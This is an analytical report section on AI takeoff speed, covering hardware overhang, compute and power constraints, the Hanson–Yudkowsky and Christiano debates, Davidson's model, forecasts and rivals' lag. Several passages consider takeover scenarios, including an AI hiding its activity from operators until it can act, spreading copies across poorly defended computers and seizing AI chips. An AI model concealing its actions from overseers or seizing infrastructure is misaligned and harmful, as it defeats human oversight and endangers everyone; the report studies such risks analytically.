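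### The same system, twenty years apart

Suppose a human-level system uses all of a $10 billion cluster, and its owner can afford exactly one such cluster. Suppose also that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. The table shows what happens if the same software arrives later and the budget stays the same.

| Delay | Copies for $10 billion | Hardware cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|
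| None | 1 | $10 billion |
| 4 years | 4 | $2.5 billion |
| 10 years | 32 | $310 million |
| 20 years | 1,024 | $9.8 million |

The owner of the late system has 1,024 copies on the first day. The owner of the early system could also reach that number, but it would take 20 years through better hardware alone, or a little under seven if the owner's spending also doubled every year.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that hardware keeps getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubled only every four years, a 20-year delay would yield 32 copies. If chips stopped improving, the delay would add no copies, and the takeoff could be late and smooth. The example also assumes that the software stays the same. An early system that made its own software more efficient could multiply without new chips, so an early takeoff would be gradual only if software self-improvement is weak.

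### Would developers leave cheap hardware unused?

Katja Grace, who led an online discussion of Bostrom's book, doubted that an overhang would remain when AI reached human level. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly make up for poor software, developers should already be using a lot of it. In the example, they would have had 20 years of falling prices to train larger models and give them more time to think. By the time somebody found the missing idea, the best existing system might already fill the $10 billion cluster. The idea would improve that system, but developers could run 1,024 copies only if the idea also let a far smaller system do the job.

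Defenders of a hardware overhang could argue that hardware is of little use until someone finds the right software idea, but they would then have to explain why one change in software makes such a difference. They could also argue that a human-level system would earn the money for more hardware. That would matter a great deal to a small team, but much less to a company that already spends billions of dollars on chips.

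Events since 2010 support Grace's view. Extra computation did make weak systems better, and developers bought it without waiting for human-level AI. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026. The IEA expected this spending to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion.

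### Many copies without idle chips

Grace's objection is about unused hardware. A modern developer can run many copies of its system without any unused hardware, because it can use its training cluster once training ends. Shulman and Sandberg's early case assumes instead that running one copy takes nearly everything its makers can afford.

The word "overhang" has several meanings. One commenter on *Taboo compute overhang*, a forum post about the confusion, would reserve it for a situation in which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A comment on the AI Impacts blog describes a different mismatch, in which nobody has access to an ability until a single training run produces it, and then anyone with the weights can run many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses the word in this last sense. A large population of copies can appear early or late,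 whether or not chips are scarce.

If human-level systems take a lot of compute to run, the 2010 picture partly holds again. A training cluster that can run 300,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each can produce 43 billion tokens an hour. That is enough to do the work of 43,000 people if an hour of human work takes a million tokens, the high end for GPT-5, but only 430 people if it takes a hundred million.

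The whole cluster would equal one person, as in Shulman and Sandberg's early case, only if an hour of human work took all 43 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.7 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. A first system that expensive seems unlikely, but one that cost $10,000 an hour would still leave the cluster with only about 170 workers, and the takeoff would start much as Shulman and Sandberg expected.

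### Which case describes 2026?

Hardware is scarce in 2026, as it would be in the early case, and no large stock of modern AI chips is sitting idle. The IEA reported in April that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Developers were also competing for grid connections, electrical equipment and capital.

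But AI Impacts' definition requires only that owners can divert hardware, and chips now serving customers could run automated researchers instead if their owners gave up the revenue. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that frontier AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold each year. At that rate, a company would have 9 to 16 times as much after two years. In the example with the $10 billion cluster, falling hardware prices alone would take six to eight years to produce the same increase.

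There would probably be much more hardware for a system that arrives in 2028 than for one that arrives now, even if every chip is busy in both years. The software for running models would also be better. Shulman and Sandberg were right that more copies could run if the system arrived later, but over the next few years most of the added hardware would come from rising spending.

Some people have concluded that developers should build powerful AI as soon as possible, while it still needs most of the world's hardware and changes would come gradually. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls this suicidal because nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

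One weakness in the case for racing is that the cluster used to train an early system could still run copies of it. Racing also encourages companies to build more chips, which a later breakthrough could use. But a pause in AI development that left chip production untouched would recreate Shulman and Sandberg's late case. If computing power kept growing threefold a year, developers would have 27 times as much after a three-year pause. It might grow more slowly, though, if buyers didn't expect better models to run on it. Sandberg considered slowing hardware progress as a precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to.

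### How quickly could a developer get more?

The owner of a human-level system will want more hardware than they already have. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how long each way of getting more takes. The second column shows how much a developer would be investing in computing when each becomes the main constraint.

| Step | Investment | Typical wait |
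|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. At its 2025 rate of growth, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until about 2035. Epoch AI is more confident that longer waits will cause a delay than it is about how long the delay will be.

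Some projects go much faster than the table suggests. The company xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Others go slower. Epoch AI expected Meta's planned Hyperion cluster to take four or five years. A chip plant is harder to rush, because the most advanced equipment comes largely from one Dutch company, ASML, and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The plant's owner then has to install it and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level.

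In a takeoff of six months, only the first two rows can make much difference, and renting only moves chips from one user to another. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so obtaining all the rest would have increased its supply only seven- to tenfold. Its rivals would have kept most of their computing, since they would want human-level systems too.

The owner would also receive hardware ordered years earlier. The IEA tracks construction by satellite and found that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centers designed specifically for AI, more than tripled over 18 months. At that pace, capacity grows by about 44 percent in six months, which is useful but small compared with the thousandfold gains in a fast takeoff.

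### Power and money

Electricity is becoming as hard to get as chips. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA. Its November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 if governments follow their stated policies (reported in Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA had projected 950 in April, so its forecast barely changed despite the building boom since then.

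Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports from the same outlook that companies will spend $4 trillion by 2030, and that 93 large AI factories have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. If all of them ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, or 85 percent of the projected increase. They won't run at full power all the time, and the IEA warned in April that developers would not complete every planned project.

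In the United States, natural gas should supply about 60 percent of data centers' electricity by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). But data centers can't quickly avoid grid delays by generating their own power from gas. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. A data center that generates its own power also needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, because its load swings sharply and it has no grid as backup. When the IEA checked American projects of this kind by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

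These figures understate the growth in computing power, because newer chips do more with each unit of electricity. The IEA expected the electricity used by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. Assuming that chips also do 40 percent more computation per unit of electricity each year, AI computing power would grow 16-fold over the five years, or about 1.7-fold a year and 15 percent in three months. This is far below the three- to fourfold annual growth of the leading companies, so either they will take a larger share of the world's supply or their growth will slow.

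Money could run short before electricity does. Technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centers from their own funds, so the pace of construction now depends on how investors feel about AI. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and look at the returns before paying for the next step. A single thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it proved a mistake.

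A working human-level system would surely make investors bolder. They might offer its owner hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks, but the owner would still have to wait for turbines, memory and ASML's chipmaking machines. Software improvements wouldn't require that wait. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware combined. If the owner could cut the computation needed for an hour of research tenfold through software alone, it could run ten times as many AI workers on the same chips.

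### Better chips, and more of them

AI can also help make the hardware it runs on. It can improve chip designs, so that each chip does more computation for the same cost or power. It can also improve production, by getting more working chips from existing plants and building new plants faster. Both help AI research, since more computing power can run more automated researchers and more of their experiments.

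A better chip design raises the world's computing power slowly because it improves only new chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so each year's output is about equal to all earlier output combined. Suppose AI designs a chip twice as powerful as the current one, and every plant switches to it at once. After a year, the world would have three times its original computing power instead of twice, a gain of 50 percent. A software improvement that doubled efficiency could reach every existing chip within days.

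The design work is only part of the delay. If a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture, test and install, AI designers who work ten times as fast would cut the total from three years to 1.2, and infinitely fast designers would cut it to one.

The production loop starts with the money that chips earn. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20. The owner can spend the other $18 on more chips, which earn money to buy still more. If a chip and its share of a data center cost $50,000, one chip running continuously would pay for a second in about four months. Since a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, factory capacity would limit this loop long before a lack of money did.

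80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the chip loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. One piece of evidence for the chip loop is that AI companies' revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year while their computing power has grown three- to fourfold. But better software also raised revenue over those years, and investors paid for many of the chips, so the figures don't show that the loop already pays for itself.

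The history of chipmaking is better evidence. 80,000 Hours says that each doubling of investment in semiconductors brought five times as much computing power. But by its own figures, investment rose 18-fold and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, which works out to about 27 times for each doubling of investment. That is nearly five doublings of computing power, about the same return as in Thorstad's chip figures.

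The chip loop could sustain a software loop that is slightly too weak to keep going on its own. The rough calculation that divided past progress between people and chips gave returns of about 0.9 on fixed hardware, just below the threshold for acceleration. If the supply of chips grew in step with research labor, the same figures would give returns of about 1.5. Software progress could then slow after an initial burst and speed up again as new chips arrived.

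That second acceleration would take years. 80,000 Hours describes two scenarios. In the faster one, the software loop produces an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months, and chips and robots become important later. In the slower one, the software loop contributes little, and the acceleration builds over 5 to 20 years as revenue from AI workers pays for more chips and robots eventually help build the factories.

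## What changes if the world is no longer like today's?

In the usual picture of a fast takeoff, one human-level AI appears in a world otherwise like today's, where people do most of the work, many computers are poorly defended, and no other AI comes close. If the system arrives decades from now, robots might run most factories, weaker AI might have fixed most security flaws, and rival developers might have systems that are nearly as good. People who raise this objection can accept that AI can improve itself, but they argue that nobody can predict what a future system would do by imagining it in today's world.

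### Speed and lead

A changed world could affect how fast the best AI systems improve, or how far one system gets ahead of all the others. We can often learn little about one from an argument about the other.

If weaker AI has already transformed the world, the arrival of human-level AI is a less abrupt change, but progress isn't slow. Suppose 1,000 people do AI research, and the first human-level system adds the work of 9,000 more, so research effort rises tenfold. If weaker AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people, the same system raises the total from 5,000 to 14,000, which is less than threefold. Weaker AI will also have used up some of the easier improvements. But more research gets done afterwards than in the first case, because the total is 14,000 rather than 10,000.

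The effect on the leading project's lead depends on secrecy. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (a DSA, or "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough to dominate the world) compares two AI projects to two cars with a strong wind behind them. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries, its rival can use them too, just as the wind pushes both cars.

Suppose the leading project is three years ahead of its rival when research speeds up tenfold, and count a year's progress at the old pace as one unit. If public discoveries move both projects forward nine units over the next year and the leader adds one unit of its own, its lead grows from three units to four. But the rival now advances nine units a year, so it is only about five months behind. If the leader instead makes all ten units of progress in secret while the rival continues at one unit a year,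 the lead grows to 12 units, which the rival would need 12 years to cover at its current pace.

### One project against a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether one project could get that far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson thought investors should ask for a lot of evidence before believing such a plan. Tools often help improve other tools, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

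Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have changed even if the team had seen modern software, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users.

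Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He seems right about Engelbart. Engelbart's tools helped his staff but left their brains as they were, while a human-level AI could help build a better researcher. A developer with hundreds of thousands of copies of such an AI would also have a large community of its own, although the copies might share blind spots.

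Hanson also listed factors that affect the gap between competitors. It widens if their resources differ greatly, if early wins help to secure later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Leaked information, shared standards and a need for one another's products narrow it. Farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them.

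According to Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the writer J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI trying to turn itself into a world superpower would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their resources and machinery. Hall thought the AI would do better to specialize and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

This argument is strong when applied to an AI system's power, but weak when applied to the speed of AI progress. To improve AI faster than people can, a system has to outdo the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, while its owner can keep buying chips and electricity from everyone else. The system would have to match the wider economy only if it were to do without those suppliers or overpower them.

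Tomasik expects a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps. He cites Hanson's nine years in AI research, during which no choice of architecture made a huge difference compared with other reasonable ones. He also cites Sandberg's point that growing knowledge forces people to specialize, so a small group can't easily get far ahead in every field.

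Both points have since weakened. Gundlach's results suggest that some design choices matter enormously at large scale, and one model can now hold expert knowledge in more fields than a small group of people can. Tomasik doesn't rule out a sharper takeoff, but he finds it more plausible that a merely human-level AI could take control of infrastructure by spreading copies of itself across the internet. This would require many poorly defended computers, but not rapid self-improvement.

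### Would weaker AI transform the world first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build AI that is merely very powerful, and that it will already have transformed the world. Inventors usually make worse versions first. He considered nuclear weapons the best counterexample, but there are special physical reasons for that jump, such as the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

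Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, it takes 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history. He expected years, not decades, between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

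In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions would exist but denied they would have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 percent of humanity's impact on the environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained only a little innovation beyond earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance.

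Some effects also have thresholds. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, because they would catch it. It might be only hours of development away from being able to hide everything, which would give it reason to act.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a mind that works across far more fields. That is evidence that such jumps are possible, but little evidence of how likely they are when thousands of people are looking for each small gain.

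Yudkowsky also argued that institutions would limit how much weak AI could change the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so a better designer would change little. Similarly, weak AI might build good self-driving cars but still be unable to get them onto the roads. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could get around such obstacles, and then he expected the world to end abruptly.

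Each of them has been partly right so far. As Christiano expected, developers have built and sold a long series of weaker systems, which have improved in fairly regular steps. But growth is far below 19 percent a year. If output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. If superintelligence arrives by then, it would come before the transformed world Christiano described.

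Takeoff could still count as slow by his measure. For example, superintelligence could appear in 2028, but the need for factories and permits could hold the economy back so that output first doubles within a single year in 2040. Output could easily have doubled over a four-year period before then. The measure tracks AI's effects on the economy, which may lag far behind AI's abilities.

### Davidson's middle case

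In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson in which AI progress is continuous but can still be very fast. The model estimates the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second level would require 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation times software efficiency) as the first. The model simulates how quickly developers would get there as they spend more and AI takes over more of the research. The median estimate was three years, with effective compute growing about 22-fold a year on average.

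*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast takeoff without sudden jumps to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski. Even assuming no jumps in progress, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five.

The speed of takeoff depends on the size of the gap and the rate of progress across it. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computation to train, so the true gap might be closer to 10-fold than 10,000-fold. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly 100-fold, while AI crosses the gap.

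| Growth in effective compute | Time to cross a 10-fold gap | Time to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 100-fold a year | 6 months | 2 years |

The gap between AI that can do 20 percent of the work and AI that can do all of it could also be large, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. Its speed and memory might let it do the first 20 percent long before it could do the rest.

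All of this happens before takeoff, which this report defines as starting at human level. Davidson guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year. He forecast people's actual use of AI separately from its capabilities, and expected use to take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent if developers could control their systems. In this middle case, superintelligence arrives while most workplaces are still adapting to much weaker AI, so the rest of the world has changed far less than the AI companies have.

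In Davidson's 2023 work, the fastest takeoffs relied heavily on developers using a larger share of the world's chips for training. His later work, including *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* and his papers for Forethought, puts more weight on AI speeding up software progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent toy model of his reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvement can sustain itself.

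Davidson's 2023 figures also imply a faster passage if human-level AI comes soon. He assumed that training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 operations. Had he assumed 10^31, he would have put the chance of a passage of under a year at 40 percent. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2027, the largest training run projected for 2027 (about 3.9 × 10^27 operations) will be equivalent to nearly 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms. In Davidson's model, an early arrival suggests that the remaining distance was short, whereas Shulman and Sandberg expected an early arrival to bring a gradual takeoff.

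### Factories, networks and defenses

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum essay, argues that even a superintelligence could not overwhelm the world within days. It would need factories, power, raw materials, and lawyers to get permits, and arranging all this would probably take years or decades. Better technology could speed up the work, but that technology would have to be built first. New inventions would also require physical experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

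One reader answered with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders custom proteins by mail and they assemble into machines that build better machines. The essay's author replied that a few days of mail would deliver very little protein, and that making more would require a laboratory. Nobody has shown that such machines are possible, so the scenario is a weak reply to a point about ordinary factories.

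The infrastructure argument would weaken if human-level AI arrived later. If less capable AI and robots had already spent twenty years automating factories and laboratories, a new system could rent or break into those facilities instead of building its own. Fast networks would let it run copies of itself in more places, and new data centers would provide more chips for them. Hardware improvements would also take less time.

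Defenders would also benefit from the same twenty years. They would have their own AI to look for break-ins, and the owners of automated factories would have good reason to check who was giving the orders. An intruder would gain overall only if the infrastructure grew faster than the defenses improved. Suppose an AI could seize 1 percent of the world's AI chips today. If the supply grew 16-fold while the vulnerable share fell to 0.1 percent, it could seize 1.6 times as much computing power as it could today. If the share fell to 0.01 percent, it could seize less than a fifth of today's amount.

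Stronger defenses don't hinder an AI whose owner has permission to use the factories. More automation therefore clearly makes faster growth more likely after human-level AI arrives, but it could help either side in a conflict.

### Is human-level AI still decades away?

Much of this debate took place when it was natural to assume that human-level AI was decades away. In an essay written largely in 2014, Tomasik gave about a 75 percent chance of human-level AI within 300 years, barring major disasters. Current forecasts are far shorter. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform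 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. It also lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs, because developers can apply many software improvements only by training new models.

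The November change rests mainly on METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic, from which the group infers that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. Such a large error is a reason for some caution about the model's next forecast, although several simpler extrapolations by the same group also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

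Other forecasts are somewhat longer but still short. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that human-level AI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is also off by a factor of three, the top of that range, its 2027 date moves to about 2030.

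If human-level AI is only a few years away, much of the changed-world objection fails. Nearly all the chips would come from plants that already exist or are under construction. Most factories would still depend on people, and governments would have had time to pass a few new laws but not to gain decades of experience. The infrastructure problem would be almost as hard as it is now.

The part of the objection about other AI still applies, because AI systems change within months. Weaker systems already do a good deal of AI research, so the first human-level system won't start the improvement loop from nothing. It will also have rivals. If forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon turn out to be as wrong as many earlier ones, the rest of the objection will apply again too.

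### How close are the rivals?

Public models give some idea of how quickly a leader's competitors catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best public models whose weights are secret. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete.

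A three-month lead, short in ordinary business, could be long in a takeoff. If human-level AI takes two years to become superintelligence, a rival three months behind has a human-level system for most of that time. If it takes six weeks, the leader reaches superintelligence before the rival reaches human-level AI. The next table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be than each rival's if the rival followed the same path with a fixed delay.

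| Time for software efficiency to double | Leader's advantage over a rival 93 days behind | Over a rival 177 days behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 2.9 times | 7.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 57 times |
| 1 week | 10,000 times | 41 million times |

At the pace Forethought estimated for early 2025 (the top row), neither delay would give the leader much advantage. With monthly doublings, the leader could run eight times as many copies as the closer rival on the same chips. The rivals therefore matter far less in a takeoff that lasts weeks than in one that lasts years.

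The delay might change. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. Competitors can also study a product on sale, but not a system its owner uses only for internal research. But the leader's closest rivals are probably other companies with secret weights, which this comparison leaves out. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. A rival with stolen weights would be behind only by the time the theft took, though its supply of chips would then limit it.

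### How fast can institutions change?

Some people who expect AI to improve quickly still expect its effects to arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

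Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Halving trial time would save just as much, and doing both would cut the total to four. They therefore want researchers to ask how institutions could safely move faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulations, instead of simply accepting the delay.

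They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. This gap is a more direct reason to doubt a fast takeoff than slow institutions are, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change, and a six-month takeoff could be over before a large drug trial finished.

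Yudkowsky also thinks institutions are slow, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects them to keep weaker AI from changing much, so the world will look fairly normal until a system can get around them. The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would still need people's permission, factories and cooperation to have large effects. Slow adoption of today's AI is consistent with both views, because today's systems still need all three.
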